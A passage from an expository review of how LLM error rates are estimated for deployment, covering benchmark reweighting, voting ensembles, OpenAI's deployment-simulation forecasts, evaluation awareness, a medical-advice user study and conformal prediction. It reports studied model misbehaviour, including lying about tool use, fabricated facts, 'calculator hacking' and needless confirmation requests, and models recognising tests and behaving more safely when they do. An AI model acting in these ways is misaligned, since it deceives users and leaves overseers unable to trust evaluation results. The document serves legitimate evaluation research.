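A user whose prompts resemble BoolQ's would hardly notice a difference between the models, but one whose prompts resemble RACE-H's would see GPT-4o fail more than twice as often.

The study's overall results are inconsistent with these scores. Under the study's own weights for the four tests, average accuracy is about 68% for GPT-4o and 80% to 81% for the other three models. Yet the study ranks GPT-4o second and estimates every model's chance of success on the next task at about 80% or more.

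A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6% was meant to show how much the profile contributes. With 1,900 simulated tasks, a simple Bayesian estimate was off by 1.3 points when its profile followed the dataset sizes and by 0.8 points when it used the true profile. With 19,000 tasks, the dataset profile did slightly better, with an error of 0.5 points against 0.7. The 90% intervals extended 0.6 to 2.9 points either way, so these differences could be chance. The wrong profile apparently gave nearly the same average as the right one, which made this a weak test. Some of HIP-LLM's own results in the larger simulation must also contain a mistake, because the medians lie below their 90% intervals.

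### Three models voting on chemical hazards

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extended HIP-LLM to systems in which several models work together. In its test case, three models read the same European Chemicals Agency page on a substance and report the substance's official hazard statements. The system returns each statement that a majority of the models report.

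Tunctürk and colleagues submitted nine substances ten times to each model, for a total of 270 calls, and excluded three calls because of server errors. Two substances had one hazard statement and seven had several. They chose a profile in which 20% of prompts involve substances with one hazard statement and 80% involve substances with several.

| | Failures, one statement | Failures, several | Envelope for the failure rate |
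|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| vote, calculated from the three models | | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| vote, fitted to its actual results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

For each type, the calculation treats the vote as failing if the voting program fails or at least two models do:

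failure rate = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

where v is the voting program's own failure rate, which they set at 0.1%. At the upper ends of the envelopes for substances with several statements, the three models fail 2.6%, 12.9% and 43.7% of the time. If they fail independently, at least two fail together 6.8% of the time, and the voting program raises this to 6.9%. The figure for single-statement substances is 3.4%, so the profile gives 0.2 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 6.9, or about 6.2%.

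Voting protected the system against the weakest model but did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. If the voting program failed 5% of the time, the range for the system's error rate would rise to 8.3–10.8%, only slightly better than Gemini's.

The envelopes are too narrow because they reflect only the range of priors and were calculated as if ten runs on one substance were ten separate demands. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, GPT-5-mini's envelope widened to 0.4%–33.5%, and the calculated envelope for the vote widened to 4.8%–40.7%. Nine substances are too few to tell whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is better.

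The paper also gives a formula for a profile estimated from a usage log. If m of M logged demands belong to a type, its expected share lies between m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s), where s is the weight of the prior. With 10 of 50 demands and s = 2, the range is 19% to 23%. This range reflects only uncertainty about the prior, not the sampling error, which is about 11 points either way for a 50-entry log. The experiment had no log and did not use the formula.

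### Whether open-ended prompts have stable types

All of these calculations depend on dividing prompts into types, but there is no established way to divide open-ended prompts so that each type has a stable error rate. HIP-LLM leaves the division to the assessor, and its experiments took the types and their shares from existing benchmarks. Tunctürk and colleagues sorted substances by the number of hazard statements in the official record, which is the answer the system is supposed to find. An operator could not sort new requests that way and would need a substitute, such as molecular size. The climate study also acknowledges that its choice of topics may have influenced its conclusions.

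In the chemical results, error rates differed widely between substances of the same type. Qwen failed all ten times on three of the seven substances with several statements and never on the other four. Those 30 failures give an average of 43%, which is not its failure rate on any of the seven. If a company's only substances with several statements were the three Qwen failed on, it would see Qwen fail on them every time, even if the share of each type stayed the same.

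Finer types reduce this problem but leave fewer test prompts in each type. If each type is a single exact prompt, q(x) is stable, but almost none of the new prompts will have appeared in the test. A few broad types cover nearly all the new prompts, but the prompts within each type can change. Even an intermediate choice, such as dividing 10,000 test prompts into 1,000 types, leaves only ten prompts per type. If a type's true error rate is 30%, an estimate from ten prompts has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way.

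Some researchers use a program to calculate the weights instead. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) fits statistical models to the prompts of an old and a new coding benchmark, uses them to weight each old prompt, and predicts the score on the new benchmark without running any of the generated code. This removes the need to sort prompts into types, but it still assumes that prompts the program treats as similar have similar error rates.

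q(x) may vary within a type as long as its average stays the same, which weakens the objection. A tester can check whether the average is stable by calculating type rates from one group of users and seeing whether they predict the overall rate for another. Zhao likewise proposes judging a profile by whether it helps to predict later failures. Until such a check succeeds, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. If the error rates in the first example could be 0.5% to 2% for common facts, 20% to 45% for rare facts and 35% to 70% for false premises, the new users' rate would be between 15% and 33%.

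Once the new users start sending prompts, the tester no longer needs prompt types. If the true error rate is 22.4%, they can estimate it to within about 3.7 percentage points by grading one answer to each of 500 randomly sampled prompts from these users.

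## How well tests before release predict behaviour in real use

Before releasing a model, a developer has to predict its behaviour from older prompts, because it can't sample new users' prompts until those users have the model. Two studies published in 2026 compared test results with what happened when people used the models. One used ChatGPT conversations, and the other asked members of the public to work through medical problems with a model's help.

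### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method they developed at OpenAI. The researchers draw user messages at random from real conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Because prompts appear in the test about as often as users send them, the researchers don't need to reweight the forecast unless usage changes.

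A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each simulated reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing a search result. The share of simulated replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the same grader checks the tested model's actual replies.

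Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release. They revised these afterwards with a more realistic simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results.

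Two simpler forecasts served as comparisons for the method. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, so it measures errors on prompts likely to provoke them. It covers nine of the content categories. The other assumes that every rate is the same as the previous model's.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding on a release wants to know whether each misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues simulated both the old and the new model and compared the two rates, so a bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out. Where the production rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of such cases.

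The difficult prompts sometimes predicted a change in the wrong direction. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in production, but the failure rate on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts failed to predict were in extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the prompts could not detect a change. Without extremism, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases, compared with 9 of 10 for the other method, a much smaller gap.

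Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by telling the common ones from the rare ones. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecast and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

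The next table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results. Fabricated facts are statements the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. Calculator hacking means using the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
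| asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Chance can't explain an error that large. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, it was based on about three cases of calculator hacking, while the actual rate would have produced about 70.

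To compare the forecasts formally, Williams and colleagues scored each predicted rate p by how improbable it made the observed result:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

In predicting how often production replies would show each misbehaviour, the simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The average depends mainly on the common misbehaviours. The simulation did worse relative to the no-change forecast on fabricated facts, where it was wrong by a factor of 2.5, than on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as common.

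GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, so it is hard to improve on a forecast of no change. The simulation came closer than that forecast to the actual rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the nine that changed less. But developers don't know beforehand which rates will change, so they can't choose the better forecast for each category.

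The simulation scored better than rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

### A mismatched environment and a mismatched prompt mix

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users send different prompts than the old model's users did. It can also be wrong because the simulation differs from the live service, for example in how a search tool responds, so the model replies differently to the same prompt. Reweighting the prompts could correct only the first error, because the second changes q(x).

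Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4 on 5.2) for the simulated rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and r(5.4 on 5.4) for the rate when it continues its own. Then

forecast / actual = [r(5.4 on 5.2) / r(5.4 on 5.4)] × [r(5.4 on 5.4) / actual]

The first ratio compares two rates from the same model and simulation, so it measures the effect of the prompt mix. The second compares two rates from the same model and source of prompts, so it measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel. If old prompts doubled a rate and the simulation halved it, the forecast would be exactly right despite both errors.

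The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the mismatch must have reduced the forecast for calculator hacking at least eightfold. That misbehaviour involves a browser tool, and a simulation that handles tools differently could easily miss it. But Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

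The prompt mix had a smaller effect here, but not a negligible one. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may have caused some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. They also warn that old conversations may be a poor guide when a new model can do things its predecessor could not, since users will ask for those things.

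Reproducing the environment is hardest when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and a developer cannot let an untested model act on live systems to measure how often it does damage. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the coding agent Codex. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

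To measure how realistic the simulation was, a third model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and judged which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no help and 49.5% when it had all the help provided. Guessing would give 50%, so with all the help, the judge could not tell them apart. The experiment did not compare forecasts of a new agent's misbehaviour with what the agent did in production.

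### Old public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversation logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

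The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with about 50% for guessing. For a misbehaviour that occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies, a 2.44-fold error would mean a forecast of about 41 or 244. Forecasts with errors this large can separate a common problem from a rare one, but can't show whether a new model is slightly safer than the last.

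Outsiders also cannot read the models' full reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader recognise deception. Without it, the average error on the deception-related categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. The conversations in WildChat were with OpenAI's models, so they may be less useful for forecasting how another company's model will behave.

### Whose conversations and which errors

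The evidence comes from one company and one family of models. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, programs that call the model directly, temporary chats, and conversations with file attachments. The forecasts therefore don't cover a law firm that uploads contracts, for example.

Good agreement between forecast and outcome also doesn't show that the rates are correct, because the same grader produced both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a misbehaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 simulated replies and 20 of every 100,000 production replies. If the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 50 harmless replies per 100,000, the measured rates are about 55 and 70. The forecast then seems to be off by a factor of 1.3 when it is actually off by a factor of four. OpenAI had checked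 its graders beforehand, but at rates this low even rare false alarms can distort the comparison.

The categories also leave out most factual errors. If a model gives the wrong date for a treaty and nothing in its reasoning indicates doubt, the reply does not count as fabricated. By this definition, GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in 0.27% of replies, whereas in a separate OpenAI test, 5.8% of its replies contained a major factual error. Replaying conversations could also work for ordinary factual errors if the grader looked up the answers, but Williams and colleagues did not test this.

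The method can find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody listed in advance. An automated review of the simulated replies would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. For GPT-5.4, a review of about 700,000 production conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues designed that review to find any kind that occurred in at least about 3 of 100,000 replies, and rarer failures need other methods.

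### Prompts that look like tests

A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test, even when its subject matches what users ask about. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 4% of the rest (again, invented figures). If it classifies 95% of test conversations and 5% of real ones as tests, it will misbehave in 1.15% of conversations in testing and 3.85% in use.

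Traditional tests are easy for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The tests included competition mathematics, software repair, and situations designed to tempt a model to deceive. Separate monitors checked the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or about how someone would oversee or grade its work.

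| Share of transcripts | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| model's reasoning says it is in a test (alignment tests only) | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| model reasons about oversight or grading | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in production came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production, so using real messages removes most of the clues.

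The first row shows that a model can tell the two kinds of transcript apart when asked, but not that it thought about the distinction while working or acted differently as a result. The other rows come closer to measuring this, but they depend on the model writing down its suspicion. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time in experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

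Newer models consider whether they are being evaluated much more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

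Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but it measures something narrower. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can use the 43% figure to correct a test result.

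Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they introduced it. In that case, the model looks safer than it is when it recognises a test. But a test could overstate how often a model makes factual errors in ordinary use, because a model that thinks a question is from an exam might guess instead of abstaining, as GPT-5-mini did when told that only correct answers would earn credit.

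More realistic tests can reduce the problem. AISI built a test setting that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test there than in the standard version of Petri, Anthropic's testing tool.

### Medical advice with and without a human user

Even if a model behaves identically in testing and in use, people may not get the same results from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having the problem described. They then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

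Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Each group provided 600 responses.

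The researchers also gave the models the full case descriptions directly, 60 times per case. The table compares these results with how often the models mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants.

| | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
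| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, while participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

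The table shows that the advantage fell by about 26 percentage points before a relevant condition came up in the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

The prompts caused part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

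The second loss occurs when participants choose among the models' suggestions, so it is not a model error in the usual sense. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than the models' suggestions overall. Deployment simulation uses what people actually wrote, so it would capture the effect of incomplete messages. But it grades the model's reply, so it would not measure what the reader does with the reply.

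Two cheaper tests failed to predict these results. For one, Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores on the questions for a given case were largely unrelated to how well participants did on that case. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20%.

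The other test replaced each participant with GPT-4o, told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the human results. They were also too uniform, since for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. How often they named a relevant condition in a case was unrelated to how difficult real people found that case.

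The participants were not ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them better or take more care with the answer. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better when given the case descriptions directly. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether such gains would help people who use the models or only widen the gap between the models' results and the users' results.

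## Conformal prediction and the conditions on its guarantee

With conformal prediction, an operator chooses an acceptable error rate and then adjusts the system's output to meet it, whereas forecasting the error rate leaves the wrong answers unchanged. On a multiple-choice question, the system may return two options instead of one, and in free text it deletes doubtful claims. The guarantee that the system meets the chosen rate has a short proof and holds for any model, provided that the new prompts are exchangeable with the ones used to set up the system.

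### From calibration scores to a threshold

The usual version is called split conformal prediction. The operator collects n prompts with known correct answers, the calibration set, and chooses α, the share of errors to tolerate. There are three steps:

1. Give each calibration prompt a score for how badly its correct answer fits the model's output. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
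2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
3. For a new prompt, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration prompts and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, it returns Canberra (0.70) and Sydney (0.25) but not Melbourne (0.05).

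Coverage is the probability that the returned set contains the correct answer. If no two scores are tied, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

or between 90% and 91% in this example. The new prompt's correct answer has a score too, although nobody knows it yet. If the new prompt is exchangeable with the 99 calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be realistic. A poor model simply gets larger sets.

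The position uses n + 1 because the new prompt is ranked along with the n calibration prompts. For a 90% guarantee with eight calibration prompts, the formula gives the ninth position, but there are only eight scores, so the system has to return every answer. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine calibration prompts, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold will get coverage somewhat above or below 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets of 99 prompts and about 1 point across sets of 1,000.

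### Deleting claims from free text

A free-text answer has no list of options to choose from. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, solved this problem by making the answer less specific. GPT-4 writes a response and splits it into separate claims, each of which gets a confidence score. The most promising scoring method samples five more responses to the same prompt and counts how many support the claim.

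Human graders mark each claim in the calibration responses as correct or not, and a program finds the lowest cut-off for each response that leaves only correct claims. If a response's claims score 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the one scoring 3 is false, the cut-off has to be above 3. The threshold for new responses is the corrected quantile of these cut-offs. The system deletes every claim that scores below the threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text. By the same ranking argument, at least 1 − α of the filtered responses contain no claim that the graders would call false, as long as GPT-4 adds nothing when it joins the claims.

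Mohri and Hashimoto annotated GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Filtering raised the share of error-free biographies from about 25% to about 80% and left around half of the claims. On competition mathematics, deleting about 10% of the steps raised the share of error-free responses by about 15 percentage points. They also split the prompts randomly in half 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average result was very close to the target, but the results of individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

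Counting supporting responses, like semantic entropy, misses persistent errors. The guarantee still holds, but if more than a share α of the calibration responses contain a false claim with the highest possible score, the threshold rises to the top of the scale and the filter deletes almost all claims, including correct ones.

### Coverage on average and for each prompt

Suppose 90% of prompts are easy and the system covers them 99% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and it covers them 9% of the time. Overall coverage is

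0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.90

so the system meets a 90% target exactly. A user who asks only hard questions gets 9%. The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over the prompt distribution, just as the error rate R is an average of q(x). Coverage for a particular prompt or kind of prompt is called conditional coverage, and the guarantee does not extend to it. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the factuality for one domain or user may differ significantly from the target.

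Coverage can fall below the target even on prompts where the model seems confident. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, averaged the answer probabilities of four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions and calibrated for 90% coverage. On the tenth of the questions where the models were visibly least confident, coverage was 92%. Low confidence usually means that several options have a fair probability, so the set keeps more of them. On the tenth where the correct answer had the lowest probability, coverage was 13%. Coverage is low there almost by definition, and finding those questions requires the answer key. But the result means that the failures are mostly confident mistakes, which a user cannot recognise from the size of the set.

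An operator who knows the groups in advance can calibrate each one separately to get 90% coverage in each. The operator needs enough calibration prompts from every group and a reliable way to assign new prompts to groups.

Dividing the prompts ever more finely does not lead to a guarantee for every single prompt. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) states that when the inputs vary continuously, so that none repeats, any method that achieves this guarantee must return a trivial set. For example, a program that returned every possible answer 90% of the time and nothing the other 10% would be useless, even though it would include the correct answer to each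 prompt with exactly 90% probability.

To see why, suppose a method leaves some answers out for a prompt x. Another distribution could be identical except on prompts almost exactly like x, where one of the omitted answers is correct. A calibration set would almost never contain such a prompt, so the method would almost always omit that answer under the second distribution too, and fail on x. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, but most long ones are just as unlikely to repeat. Researchers have therefore turned to weaker goals, such as coverage averaged over prompts close to the new one.

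### When the prompts change

New users usually break exchangeability. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated on one school or university subject and tested on another. They used 17 subjects from MMLU, which gave 272 pairs for each of 16 open-weight models. Every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half of the pairs.

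Their repair gives each calibration prompt an importance weight, so that those resembling the new prompts count more. A program first turns every prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A classifier then learns to tell old prompts from new ones, and its estimates provide the weights. The threshold is the smallest t for which

(total weight of calibration prompts with scores up to t) / (total weight of all calibration prompts + λ) ≥ 1 − α

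Here λ is an allowance for the new prompt. Lin and colleagues set λ to the largest weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary method.

The method becomes conservative when few calibration prompts are relevant. Suppose that 5 of 500 calibration prompts resemble the new ones and have a weight of 40 each, while the other 495 have a weight of 0.1 each. The total weight is 249.5 and λ is 40. All the calibration prompts reach only 249.5 / (249.5 + 40), or 86%, so no threshold achieves 90% and the system returns every answer.

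Reweighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and helped most where the ordinary method had fallen furthest short, but it made the sets modestly larger. It requires a batch of prompts from the new domain, but not their correct answers. The operator also has to assume that prompts with similar meanings have similar scores. Reweighting no longer guarantees 90% coverage, because the proven lower limit is 90% minus a term for the remaining differences in scores, and that term can't be measured without correct answers from the new domain.

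Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, study a more limited change, in which the new prompts come from the same groups as before but in unknown proportions. In the example with easy and hard prompts, an even split would reduce coverage to 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 9 = 54%. If sₖ is the new share of group k, the threshold that restores the target is the smallest t for which

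Σₖ sₖ mₖ(t) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where group k has nₖ calibration examples and mₖ(t) of them have scores of t or less. Wang and colleagues estimate the shares with a classifier that recognises the groups, or avoid groups altogether by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompt.

| Source of the weights | Group labels for the calibration set | New prompts required |
|---|---|---|
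| classifier applied to one prompt at a time | yes | only the prompt itself |
| classifier's average over a batch | yes | a batch, without answers |
| similarity to the new prompt | no | only the prompt itself |

The two classifier methods have proofs that depend on the classifier's accuracy, though the batch version tolerates a less accurate classifier. The similarity method has only experimental support.

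The main experiments used image classifiers. One model's coverage with the ordinary method averaged 90.5% over 100 mixes of 26 groups, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The classifier reduced the standard deviation to 0.9 points when applied to single images and 0.6 when averaged over a batch.

Wang and colleagues tested only the similarity method on language models, and they measured the share of wrong answers it flagged, not its coverage. That share varied less between mixes of trivia and school mathematics than it did with the ordinary method. But trivia and mathematics are easy to tell apart, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs on groups whose prompts look alike. No version can provide a guarantee for a group that is missing from the calibration set.

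### When the scores change but the questions do not

An operator can also break the guarantee by changing the model's settings. In the Australian example, a system calibrated at temperature 1 to keep answers with a probability of at least 0.20 would drop Sydney at temperature 0.5, because Sydney's probability falls to 0.11. This does no harm when Sydney is the wrong answer, but on a question where the model's second choice is correct, the system would drop the right answer.

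Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this with eight small models and 12 settings (three levels of numerical precision, each at four temperatures). They ran the models with 4-bit weights at temperature 0.5 and tried thresholds calibrated in each of the 12 settings. The table shows the average coverage across models for a 90% target.

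| Test | Calibrated in the same setting | Average of the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth test, of commands for a phone, the average effect was only a few points. On DBpedia-14, average coverage in the 11 other settings also varied by model, from 79.5% to 94.6%, so an operator can't apply a standard correction.

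Reweighting the prompts would not help, since their distribution is the same. An operator who knows the new setting can rerun the calibration prompts with it, but someone who uses a model through a commercial service may not learn that a setting has changed. When the setting is unknown, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate separately in every setting that might occur and use the loosest threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all cases but enlarged the sets. It requires calibration data from every possible setting, but no information about the new prompts. Pooling the data from all settings into one calibration set gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

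Replacing the model has a similar effect on claim filtering. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) filtered text from small open-weight models. They calibrated either on 50 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto collected from GPT-4 or on the small model's own responses to 50 prompts. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free responses could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some scoring methods met the target for one model, but they deleted many more correct claims and did not work as well for other models.

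The text around a question can also change the scores. Hu and Su calibrated four models on questions they answered alone, then showed them the same questions with an invented conversation in which several other models gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, with the largest drop, from 92% to 52%, on the questions where the models had been least confident. When the others all gave the correct answer, or disagreed, coverage rose to about 94%.

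Weighting by question can't correct this, because the questions are the same, so every weight is 1. The prompt distribution has changed, since the conversation is part of the prompt. But to calculate weights for whole prompts, the operator would need to know how often such conversations occur and what they contain, and anyone trying to mislead the model can change both.

Recalibrating on questions with the misleading conversations restored 90% coverage by lowering the probability an option needs to enter the prediction set from 0.103 to 0.009. This increased the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. To recalibrate this way, the operator needs examples of such conversations in advance, with correct answers, and a way to recognise which new prompts contain them.

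### What the guarantee costs

A multiple-choice system can meet any target by returning every option, and a claim filter can meet it by deleting every claim. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual measure of factuality counts an empty response as correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter reaches 90% on this measure but leaves 60% of responses empty. Only (90 − 60) / 40, or 75%, of the non-empty responses are free of errors.

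They therefore measured how many responses were not empty and how many of those were correct. They used biographies, mathematics problems and real search questions, and each prompt came with a reference text containing the information the model needed. When the target share of error-free responses was high, filtering often left responses that were empty or too vague to be useful. In another test, they replaced a quarter of the correct claims in the biographies with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free responses fell far below the target. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set raised the share again, but left many more responses empty.

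How many claims the filter keeps depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. If only 25% of responses are free of errors and the scores are no better than chance, a filter that blanks whole responses has to blank about 73% of them for 80% of its outputs to be free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto reached 80% on biographies and kept about half of the claims, so their scores were better than chance. A larger model does not necessarily produce better scores. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as the language models they tried, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

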